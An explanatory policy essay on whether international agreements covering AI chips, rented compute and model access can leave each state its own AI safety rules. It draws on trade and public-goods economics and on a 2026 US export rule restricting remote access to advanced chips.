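# National AI safety rules under international agreements on computing power and model access

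## What the agreements cover and what they leave to states

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on goods and services that move between countries. A few makers ship specialised chips to data centres around the world, developers rent processing power abroad, and people in one country use AI models that run in another. States can make flow agreements with each other, which cover only what crosses their borders, namely chips, compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and model access (permission to use a model).

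A flow agreement leaves safety rules to each state. A safety rule is a domestic legal duty meant to stop AI from causing harm, such as a duty to test a model, report serious incidents or hold back a release. This division appeals to governments that disagree about the dangers of AI, because they can trade without first settling the disagreement. There is also an economic case for separate national standards. Critics doubt that this division can work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argued that domestic regulation is not sufficient, because a model on the internet affects many countries at once. The paper's authors expected country-by-country regulation to be too weak in some places and disjointed in others.

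The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trager and colleagues instead define a frontier model as a broadly useful one that is capable enough to threaten public safety. The two definitions mostly cover the same models, though a model that is no longer among the most capable can still be dangerous.

### From the chip to the service

According to the research institute Epoch AI, a frontier AI chip has three main components: a logic die, which does the calculating and is made in the most advanced factories; stacks of high-bandwidth memory; and an advanced package that joins the two. Firms in different countries supply these components, so parts cross several borders before the finished chip is ready for export.

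The buyer installs the chips in a data centre, a building with the power and cooling to run thousands of them as one machine. The data centre's owner is often a different company from the one that develops the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that rents chips in another country has remote access, meaning it uses their computing power across the border, over a network, without receiving the chips.

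The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how training turns compute and data into a model in stages. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model with narrower datasets and feedback on its answers, which takes less compute but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

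Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers stored in computer files. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer and with far less hardware than training took. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Weights can leave a country over a network through sale, theft or free download.

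Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. The developer combines the model with a chat page, filters against harmful requests and other software, and customers send questions to this system over the internet. Other firms can connect their own products to the model in the same way. A developer may also keep a model for its own staff, or let government testers try it before release. It may instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Such an open-weight release cannot be reversed because nobody can recall the copies.

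Developers abroad can also gain some of a model's ability through ordinary online use. They can do this by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who used this method to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps others catch up but does not itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

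In a hypothetical example of the chain, State A makes the chips and is home to the model's developer. State B hosts the data centre where the developer trains and runs the model. State C has neither chips nor a developer of its own, but its residents use the model.

| What crosses the border | In what form | Between A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Physical goods | A's chip makers sell to the data centre in B |
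| Rented compute | Data and instructions over a network | A's developer trains its model on machines in B |
| Weights | Files that any holder can copy | The developer moves a copy from B to A, or publishes one for everybody |
| Online access | Questions and answers | C's residents use a model that runs in B, on terms that A's developer sets |
| Access for testing | A trial of the model before release | A's developer lets C's government examine the model |

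Real supply chains involve more countries and companies than this. No single country makes every part of a frontier chip, and a large developer may rent computing power from several cloud companies at once.

### A secure data centre can train an untested model

A state that allows chip exports can ask for security conditions, which are duties to keep chips or model weights from theft, diversion or barred users. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes one that resembles the checks banks make on new customers. Before renting out large amounts of compute, the provider verifies the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose.

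Suppose State A sells chips to the data centre in State B on such terms. Guards watch the gates, and the operator can account for every chip. A software company from an approved country passes the checks, rents the machines for three months and trains a frontier model. Nobody tests whether the model can help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and the company releases it to customers the week training ends. State A has no complaint under the agreement because the operator has met every condition. The conditions cover who holds the chips and who may use them, but not what the model can do.

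Inspectors checking compliance with an agreement could find the chips in a data centre without learning anything about the safety tests. Sastry and colleagues point out that detecting a data centre does not identify the models inside it. To identify the models, the owner would have to monitor and report what customers run, which raises privacy concerns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, likewise lists the number and location of chips separately from whether an AI system follows its declared protocols.

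Good testing does not protect a model from theft. A developer may examine its model for months and then store the weights on a poorly defended server. A thief who copies them can run the model without the online service's filters and monitoring, and in a place where no safety rule applies. A government that cares about safety therefore has reason to want good security too.

Screening customers by their stated purpose resembles a safety rule, because a provider that turns away anyone who wants to design weapons is preventing harm. But the provider relies on what the customer declares before training begins, and an honest customer with a harmless purpose can still produce a dangerous model.

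### What safety rules bind

Safety rules apply at different stages of a model's life, and a state may regulate one stage but not others. Some rules apply to training. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations), until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Ansari explains that the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

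Other rules cover internal use, when a developer's own staff use a model that outsiders may never have seen. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Rules on release apply when a model is made available to the public. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment of public services that can sway opinion. Finally, a state can regulate what customers do with a model. The EU forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes.

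The distinction matters for the three states because the rules bind people who live in different places. State C has many customers and no developer. It can regulate use and set terms for services entering its market, but models reach its residents only after being trained elsewhere. State C may not be able to see internal use in State A at all. Even specialists outside the companies have little information about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internal deployment among the areas where the lack of public information is worst.

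### Why chips are easier to control than models

Governments that want to control AI at the border tend to start with chips. Sastry and colleagues trace this to four properties. Large collections of chips are easy to spot because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that draw dozens of megawatts; by the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity across all its sites was about 1.9 gigawatts, according to company figures reported by Epoch AI. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever physically holds them can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Officials can count chips and measure how many calculations each performs per second. Finally, very few companies make them.

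Weights have almost none of these advantages. Copying them costs next to nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice that they have been copied. The legal tools for protecting information, such as patents, contracts and criminal law, work poorly across borders. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

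Chip supply is concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the circuits of the most advanced chips, according to Gizmodo, which cites Bloomberg. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to figures that Epoch AI uses. In Epoch AI data from January 2026, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the total computing power of AI chips, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

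Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, though less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch infers many sales volumes from company revenues, and its ownership data do not cover every owner.

The point in this chain where a government applies a limit affects how many non-AI products it also restricts. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. A limit on packaging or memory would therefore fall mostly on AI, while a limit on all output from the most advanced factories would also affect a large volume of other products.

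Because chips have few sellers, governments can more easily decide who may buy one than find out what happens to it afterwards. Export controls, the national laws that require a licence before listed goods go abroad, assume that governments can verify how a chip is used after the sale, notice diversion through third countries and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent compute. Ansari considers these assumptions untested, and the controls provide no way to do any of this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly says that a developer can avoid checks on the location or shipment of chips by leasing capacity in another jurisdiction. Technical change may weaken the controls further, because developers are learning to spread training over several data centres, which makes them less dependent on the huge sites that are easiest to find.

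### Three states with different rules

Three hypothetical states sign an agreement on chips, rented compute and model access. State A requires its developers to report large training runs. State B has no AI safety law, only guards and customer checks at its data centre. State C requires a safety assessment before any AI service opens to its public. Can they keep these different safety rules while agreeing only on what passes between them?

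Such an agreement need not stop states from setting different safety rules, but the way AI reaches people puts pressure on them. A developer in state A, which has a reporting duty, might set up a subsidiary in state B, which has no safety law, and train its next model there. The model would then be out of reach of A's duty if that duty covers only domestic companies. State C can turn away an online service that skips the assessment it requires, but if the developer publishes the weights, C's residents can download the model and run it on their own or rented machines. They may also be harmed by a model that none of them uses. Trager and colleagues give the example of a biological agent that someone designs with the help of AI in one country and releases far away. State C would then have good reason to care about B's lack of a safety law, but an agreement on chips, compute and access would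 give it no say in the matter.

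## The argument that agreement at the border is enough

Suppose States A, B and C sign a flow agreement and nothing else. The case for leaving AI safety to each of them rests on five premises:

1. The agreement leaves each state legally free to regulate AI at home.
2. Each state is free in practice too, so that it does not lose chips or models it needs because of the rules it chooses.
3. One state's lax rules hurt other states only through trade, or hurt them little.
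4. Each state can apply its rules to the AI systems that affect its residents.
5. Competition does not push rules below what each state would choose alone.

If all five hold, a treaty on safety adds little. The state that adopts a rule bears the burden, its own residents get the protection, and nobody abroad has grounds to object, so each state can choose the rule that suits it.

States have good reasons to choose differently. State C has no developer, so a law on training would create work for its officials without protecting anyone. A state with strong courts may let victims sue after an accident, while a state with slow courts may prefer to ban a few dangerous uses. Values also differ, and other governments may not share the EU's objection to employers using AI to infer workers' emotions. Suppose a rule costs 4 in each state but prevents harm worth 6 in one and only 1 in another, with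 no effects abroad. Together, the two states lose 1 if both adopt the rule but gain 2 if only the first does.

*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* likewise starts from the view that cooperation is costly and that many AI issues do not need it. It gives four reasons for states to cooperate: effects on people across the border, companies that move to escape regulation, governments with unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for national systems to work together. Effects across the border contradict the third premise, and companies that move threaten the fifth. The fourth premise requires a government to apply its rules to foreign systems, which it may be unable to do without expert staff. The need for national systems to work together remains even if all five premises hold, because a developer may still have to run a different set of tests for every country.

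### When states affect each other only through trade

Economists worked out a version of this argument for labour and environmental standards. Around 2000, governments were debating a World Trade Organization (WTO) "social clause" that would have let members restrict imports from countries that fell short of minimum labour standards. Bagwell and Staiger (2001), in *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions*, argued that the WTO did not need one. In their model, each government can set its own standards as long as it protects the market access it has promised the others.

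The model has two countries that trade two goods under perfect competition, so no company is big enough to influence prices. Each government sets a tariff and a domestic standard, such as a limit on pollution. Its welfare is W(s, p, w), where s is its own standard, p is the price inside the country and w is the world price before tariffs. The formula does not include the other country's standard, which therefore matters only if it changes the world price. Bagwell and Staiger deliberately leave out harm that crosses borders in any other way, and they do not study enforcement. They assume little about what governments want, so the result holds both for a government that maximises national income and for one that favours particular industries.

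For example, a country that imports steel and has no trade agreement will put a tariff on it. Foreign mills lower their prices to keep some of their sales, so they pay part of the tariff, which leads the government to set it too high. The government's pollution limit for domestic mills is still efficient, given the amount of steel the country imports. The government has already chosen the combination of tariff and limit that suits it best, and it could do better only by moving the world price at the foreign mills' expense. The only inefficiency is that the country imports too little steel.

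Now the two countries agree to cap their tariffs and say nothing about pollution. The government can no longer raise the tariff, but it can relax the pollution limit. Domestic steel becomes cheaper, imports fall, and the government takes back part of the market access it has just granted. The limit ends up weaker than the government would choose if it weren't trying to reduce imports. An agreement on tariffs alone therefore distorts domestic standards.

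The remedy is to protect market access itself, which Bagwell and Staiger define as the volume of imports a country would accept at a given world price. The government may still relax its pollution limit, but it must make up for the lost imports, for instance by cutting its tariff further. Since it can no longer pass costs to foreigners, it sets the limit for domestic reasons only. WTO law already has a tool for this, the non-violation complaint, which lets a government seek compensation when another member's policy undermines promised access without breaking any rule.

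This works less well for a country that wants a stricter limit. Stricter rules raise domestic mills' costs and draw in more imports than the government promised to accept. The government cannot raise its tariff above the cap to restore the balance, so it may put off the stricter rule. Bagwell and Staiger therefore see some truth in the fear of a race to the bottom, in which countries keep standards low for the sake of trade. They would let a government raise its tariff by enough to cancel out the extra imports. With that change, they show, negotiations over tariffs alone can achieve any efficient combination of tariffs and standards.

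The theory has rarely been tested in practice. From 1947 to 1995, only 14 of more than 250 proceedings centred on non-violation complaints, and none of these explicitly concerned labour or environmental standards. Bagwell and Staiger concede that the trade effects of a domestic policy are hard to measure, but add that the right to complain may itself restrain governments.

Bagwell and Staiger's model assumes perfect competition, but chip supply is too concentrated for that. They also study import policy, whereas a chip agreement is mostly about exports. They note that taxes on exports and on imports are equivalent in such models, so the reasoning could extend to a state that restricts chip exports to raise the price, but it does not cover a state that restricts them to keep a rival's army weak.

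Even where the model fits, states cannot ignore how their rules affect trade. If State C's safety assessment keeps foreign developers away, C has cut the access it promised and may owe compensation. Such disputes are common in ordinary trade. Staiger and Sykes (2009), in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation*, observed that the concern in formal models is standards that are too lax, while most WTO complaints allege that regulations are too strict. Bagwell and Staiger, in *National Sovereignty in an Interdependent World*, argue that careful design can reduce, and sometimes remove, the conflict between international goals and national sovereignty.

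The assumption that matters most for AI is that one country's standard has no direct effect on another's welfare, since the welfare formula has no term for it. If a careless developer in B can cause a disaster in A, A's welfare depends directly on B's standard, and securing A's trade would not change that.

### Three ways that harm can spread

Some AI harm stays largely within one country. When an employer's hiring software unfairly rejects applicants, the people harmed are mostly in the country that allowed the software. Other states can ban or permit it as they like. The third premise is sound for this kind of harm.

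In other cases, each careless state adds to a harm that many states share. Fraudsters, for example, use AI to clone voices and telephone victims all over the world. If one state makes its AI services check for such abuse, there are somewhat fewer calls everywhere, but most of the people this protects live abroad, so the state's government has little reason to take them into account.

Climate policy has the same structure, and Nordhaus (2015) calculated the shortfall in *Climate Clubs*. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions multiplied by its own share of the world economy. Ten equal countries would each set a tenth of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of national economies, the average is about 12 per cent of the efficient price. The same logic applies to AI wherever most of the victims live abroad,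 but the 12 per cent figure does not, because AI harm need not fall on countries in proportion to their size.

Harm can also depend on the least careful state alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasts it with the usual assumption that contributions add up. A correction to the article (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the formula X = min xᵢ, meaning that the protection X that everyone enjoys equals the smallest contribution xᵢ that any member makes. If three states score 9, 8 and 2 for care, all three have protection of 2, and the first gains nothing by moving from 9 to 10.

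Releasing a dangerous model's weights is close to a weakest-link problem, because one state's permission is enough to expose all the others, although each state can still prepare its hospitals and defend its networks. A state's carefulness matters only if somebody there can obtain or train such a model, so a state cannot be the weakest link while it has neither chips nor a developer. A chip agreement could therefore improve everyone's protection by keeping large amounts of compute away from a careless state, even though the agreement contains no safety rules.

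Hirshleifer's article also describes a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. A good method for testing models might work this way, since one state can pay for the research and publish it for all. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride, or rely on others' efforts, most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who does less also lowers their own protection. Their experiments, in which participants chose one after another, strongly confirmed both predictions.

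That is encouraging for AI safety, but less so when states cannot see one another's costs. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, by Barbieri and Malueg, studies a weakest-link model in which each participant knows only its own cost of contributing. The model has several possible outcomes, and even the best is inefficient. A government that suspects its neighbour of finding safety rules too expensive has less reason to adopt its own.

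Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the theory of public goods to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good is one that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that does not run out as more people enjoy it. Blomquist and colleagues expect both companies and states to invest too little in safety, because each can benefit from what others do. They allow for an exception in what economists call a privileged group, whose members gain so much from the good that they supply it whatever others do. A great power with a lot to lose from an AI disaster might regulate for its own sake and protect others too. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also speed up the race between them.

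It is uncertain how much of AI's harm crosses borders. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement in which scientists meeting in Venice agreed that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". This is a judgement about systems they expect in the coming decades, not a measurement of harm so far. A government deciding about frontier models has to act on such judgements, because if it waits for a record of disasters, it will be too late to prevent them. The third premise is therefore reasonable for hiring software but hard to defend for a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen.

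### A rule that neither state adopts alone

Suppose States A and B are each considering a safety rule. A state that adopts the rule gives up 4 and prevents harm worth 3 at home and 3 in the other state. The units can be money or anything else the two governments value.

| | B adopts the rule | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the rule** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| **A does not** | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Neither gains or loses |

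Whatever B does, A loses 1 by adopting the rule, because the rule costs it 4 and prevents harm worth only 3 at home. B is in the same position. Both governments judge the danger correctly and act in their own interest, so neither adopts the rule, though each would gain 2 if both did. If the rule prevented harm worth 5 at home, each would adopt it without any agreement, like the privileged group that Blomquist and colleagues describe.

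The result changes if the two states' protection depends on the less careful of them. Suppose the harm to each state is 6 and disappears only if both adopt the rule. A state that adopts alone loses 4 and prevents no harm. But if A is sure that B will adopt, A gains 2 by adopting too and nothing by refusing. A promise that each can check is then enough, and neither needs to threaten the other. In the original example, a promise would not be enough because each state does better by breaking it.

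In the original example, suppose that A supplies B with chips and offers to continue only if B adopts the rule. Adopting it leaves B worse off by 1 on balance, so B accepts only if A's chips are worth over 1 more to it than its next-best option. If A's chips are worth 5 to B and another country offers chips worth 4.5, losing A's supply would leave B only 0.5 worse off, so B refuses.

So far, only B is under pressure to adopt the rule. A gains 3 when B adopts it, but still has no reason to adopt it too. B is then 1 worse off than if A had supplied the chips without conditions. Each state gains 2 only if A also adopts the rule. That could happen if B has something A needs, such as data centres, or if B makes A's adoption part of the bargain.

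### When the threat is believable

Cutting off supply also hurts the supplier. Suppose A would lose sales worth 2 if it stopped selling chips to B. If B refuses the rule and A carries out its threat, A is 2 worse off and B still has no rule, so A would do better to back down. If B expects this, it can ignore the threat.

The calculation is different if B needs A's chips to build the dangerous model. Stopping the chip sales then prevents the same harm that the rule would have prevented. A loses 2 in sales but avoids a harm of 3, so the threat is believable because A gains 1 by carrying it out. If B has stockpiled enough chips or can rent them in a third country, the threat is no longer believable, because A would lose its sales and prevent no harm.

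A threat is also believable when chips are scarce. If other buyers are waiting, A can sell them B's share and lose almost nothing. A supplier that deals with many countries over many years may also accept a loss now to show the others that it carries out its threats. If B gives in after one year, A has lost 2 once and gains 3 every year after that. But A's government has to hold out while its chip companies lose money, and the people who benefit from the rule may be less well organised than the companies.

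B also needs to believe that the chips will keep coming. If it suspects that A will find a new reason to stop them next year, B would lose 1 by adopting the rule without getting a secure benefit in return.

### Trade penalties and clubs

Economists have studied the same bargain on a larger scale in environmental treaties. Nordhaus explains why voluntary treaties stay small. Two countries that join forces both gain, but as more join, each member has to do more and has more to gain by leaving and letting the others carry on. In his model of identical countries, stable groups have only two or three members, however many countries there are. Nordhaus also cites the economist Scott Barrett, who reviewed existing treaties and found very few that made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those that succeeded used penalties unrelated to the problem, such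 as trade restrictions.

*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a believable threat of trade sanctions can bring about full cooperation, provided the treaty has a minimum participation clause. Under such a clause, the sanctions apply only once enough countries have joined. This coordinates governments that would otherwise wait for one another. If the threat works, every country joins and none has to restrict trade.

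Nordhaus calls his version a climate club. Members keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, by whatever policy they like, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. With a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne and no tariff, the United States is 8.2 billion dollars a year better off outside a club of rich countries. With a 4 per cent tariff, the United States gains 44.1 billion dollars a year by joining. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price he tried.

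The club is less successful at higher carbon prices. At 100 dollars a tonne, even a tariff of 10 per cent did not bring in every region. The cost of membership rises steeply with the target price, while the penalty for staying out remains the same. AI safety rules could have the same problem. Suppose A and B consider a stricter rule that costs each adopter 10 and prevents harm worth 6 in each state. Each would again gain 2 if both adopted it, but a state's own adoption would leave it 4 worse off, compared with 1 under the weaker rule. A threat to withhold chips worth 2 would therefore secure only the weaker rule.

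A more basic difference between a climate club and a chip embargo is whether members gain from applying the penalty. Nordhaus chose tariffs because a country that imposes a small one usually gains from it, so members are willing to apply it. He contrasts this with most sanctions, which hurt both sides, such as European measures against Russian energy companies that raise prices in Europe. Withholding chips resembles those sanctions, since the supplier gives up sales. His favourable results therefore do not show that states would carry out a threat to cut off compute.

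Eichner and Pethig (2015) found similar problems in a model of climate treaties backed by trade embargoes. Depending on how much countries differed, an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases, the threat of an embargo would have held a worldwide treaty together if it had been credible, and payments between members could sometimes make it credible. With AI, countries that fear a disaster but sell no chips might compensate the chip-making state for its lost sales.

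Retaliation is another danger. Nordhaus assumes that countries would amend trade law to forbid it, and he says they should reserve such clubs for especially grave threats because of the risk to the trading system. A state that loses access to chips might restrict mineral exports in return, or spend heavily on making its own chips, which would weaken the supplier's threat to withhold chips in later years.

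Bagwell and Staiger reject the social clause on different grounds. In their model, a country keeps its standards weak because stricter ones would reduce its trade, not because standards abroad are low. Shutting out imports from low-standard countries would therefore not address the problem, except in the special case where every country ought to have the same standard. This objection is compatible with Nordhaus's proposal because their model excludes direct harm across borders, which is the problem he addresses. Linking chips to safety rules makes sense only for AI risks that directly harm other countries. Where the harm is purely local, it would be interference without a benefit.

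Powerful suppliers may also write rules that suit themselves. Blomquist and colleagues worry that a few countries will make safety decisions for everyone, and that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries' development. In the two-state example, B accepts any rule that is less of a burden than losing A's chips, including one that shields A's companies from competition without making anyone safer.

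Bargaining is also easier in a climate club, Nordhaus argues, because its members negotiate over a single number, the carbon price. AI safety has no comparable number, so a government could satisfy its supplier by passing a law that requires testing, and still make the tests so easy that every model passes.

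## Agreements and controls limited to chips and computing power

One government often decides alone who may receive AI chips. The United States licenses exports of the most advanced chips under its own law and can change the terms without asking the buyer's government. These rules are not international agreements, even when a foreign government must do a lot to meet them. States have also made a few agreements on sensitive goods and supply chains, but these leave each state to decide on its own export licences.

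### Who may rent American chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of importers of the best American chips, and that data centres in the region sold computing time to customers in China.

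In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, acted against this trade. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule targets companies (here called "covered companies") with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

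Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. The aggregate is the sum for all the chips concerned. The Bureau does not express the threshold as a number of chips, so National Law Review calculated it for several products. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes at least 758 of them to exceed the threshold, compared with 334 of Nvidia's newer B200.

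That is few compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model, but a covered company could stay just under the licence threshold and still train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk in a little over a year. Twelve million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second when the chips work with 16-bit numbers. Assuming the chips average 40 per cent of that peak during training, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 386 days. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the old US reporting threshold, would take more than ten years.

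A company cannot avoid the limit by renting from several sites that work together. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two data centres. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the threshold, but together they provide 12.7 million. The rule adds them up if their networks let them share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and a digital link is enough. The total includes only the computing power that covered companies can use, so a huge data centre stays below the threshold if it rents only a few hundred chips to them.

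A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is still a covered company because of its parent, so using an address outside China does not avoid the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers some customers with no such parent, if they train models for a covered company, take part in the training, or provide models to one. A chip seller may therefore have to find out what its customer's customers do with their models.

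The seller does this by collecting the data centre's own customer checks. These must show whether any customer has a direct or indirect owner or controller that is based in Macau or one of the 22 embargoed countries, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller is legally presumed to know of the forbidden use unless it can resolve the doubt. A data centre that starts renting to covered companies after delivery needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips. One that already did so before the rule has 90 days to obtain a licence.

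The rule has two notable gaps. It exempts systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement and the system doesn't generate new content. Its text also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents computing time inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, chips in an American data centre have never been exported.

### Five countries that need a licence

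Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk there that chips end up with barred users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Their suppliers must instead send the Bureau monthly reports listing the parties, their parent companies, and the type, quantity and performance of the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

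The exemption does not let American companies rent freely to China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the worldwide limit on renting to covered companies has no exception for data centres that US companies operate.

For the five countries, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that officials reviewing an application consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how well its government cooperates with the Bureau on enforcement. A country can improve its chances by policing its borders and data centres. The listed considerations do not include whether it has passed an AI safety law.

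### What the rule leaves out

None of the conditions that the law firms describe concerns model safety. A developer does not have to test its model, report accidents or delay a release to rent the chips, and the host country does not have to require any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security does mention dangers that a safety regulator would recognise, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on other states. But it worries about hostile states deliberately using advanced models for these purposes, and its remedy is to keep computing power away from their companies.

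The rule can therefore restrict a careful developer more than a careless one. A Canadian company with no ties to a covered company may rent 50,000 chips in Norway and train a model that nobody tests, and the limit on renting will not apply. But if a Chinese company rents more than 757 H100s, its data centre's supplier needs a licence, even if the company tests every model thoroughly.

The pressure on foreign governments concerns security. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status among the possible consequences. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such disclosures would help officials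 trace chips but would not help them assess models.

Malaysia thus remains free to write strict AI safety rules, lenient ones or none, which fits the first premise of the case for agreement at the border, that states keep their legal freedom. But that freedom depends on how Washington uses its discretion. Officials can refuse a licence on the broad ground of "foreign policy", and because they decide case by case, they could ask an applicant for promises about safety.

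Even when the United States allows chip sales to China, it limits who gets the chips and how many. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows exports of certain chips there on several conditions. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. The conditions also protect American buyers from shortages.

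### A disputed legal basis

It is unclear whether the Bureau has the power to regulate rented compute. Its main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau used to advise cloud companies that its regulations didn't apply to sales of computing capacity, since the seller ships nothing to the user. The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it.

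The rule gets round this by treating a change in how chips are used as a transfer. When a data centre in Thailand starts renting its chips to a covered company, the chips don't move, but the Bureau considers this a "transfer (in-country)" for which the operator needs a licence. The duty on exporters seems easier to defend, because exported chips do cross a border.

Since 2023, the Bureau's regulations have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The Bureau now argues that this requirement has always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. Many had assumed that renting computing power in this way was legal, and Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

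The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that government agencies disagreed about the rule.

The dispute makes supply less predictable for countries that rely on American chips. A court could strike down part of the rule, Congress could pass the missing law, or the next administration could start over. Under a treaty, these countries would have agreed to the terms and could object to changes, but under a unilateral rule they can only submit comments.

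### The rule that nobody enforced

The November rule also formally repealed the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could receive unlimited quantities. Countries under an arms embargo would almost always be refused. Every other country would have a default national limit of 790 million TPP.

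A country in the middle group could raise its limit by up to 100 per cent if its government made satisfactory national security commitments to the United States. Small orders did not count towards this limit, because a separate exception allowed one customer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The limits in the two rules compare as follows when converted into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
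|---|---|---|
| 2026 rule: rented to covered companies without a licence | 12 million | 757 |
| Diffusion Rule: small orders by one customer in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: default limit for a country | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: the same with full security commitments | 1,580 million | 100,000 |

The 2026 limit applies to the computing power that covered companies can use at any one time, while the Diffusion Rule limited chip deliveries.

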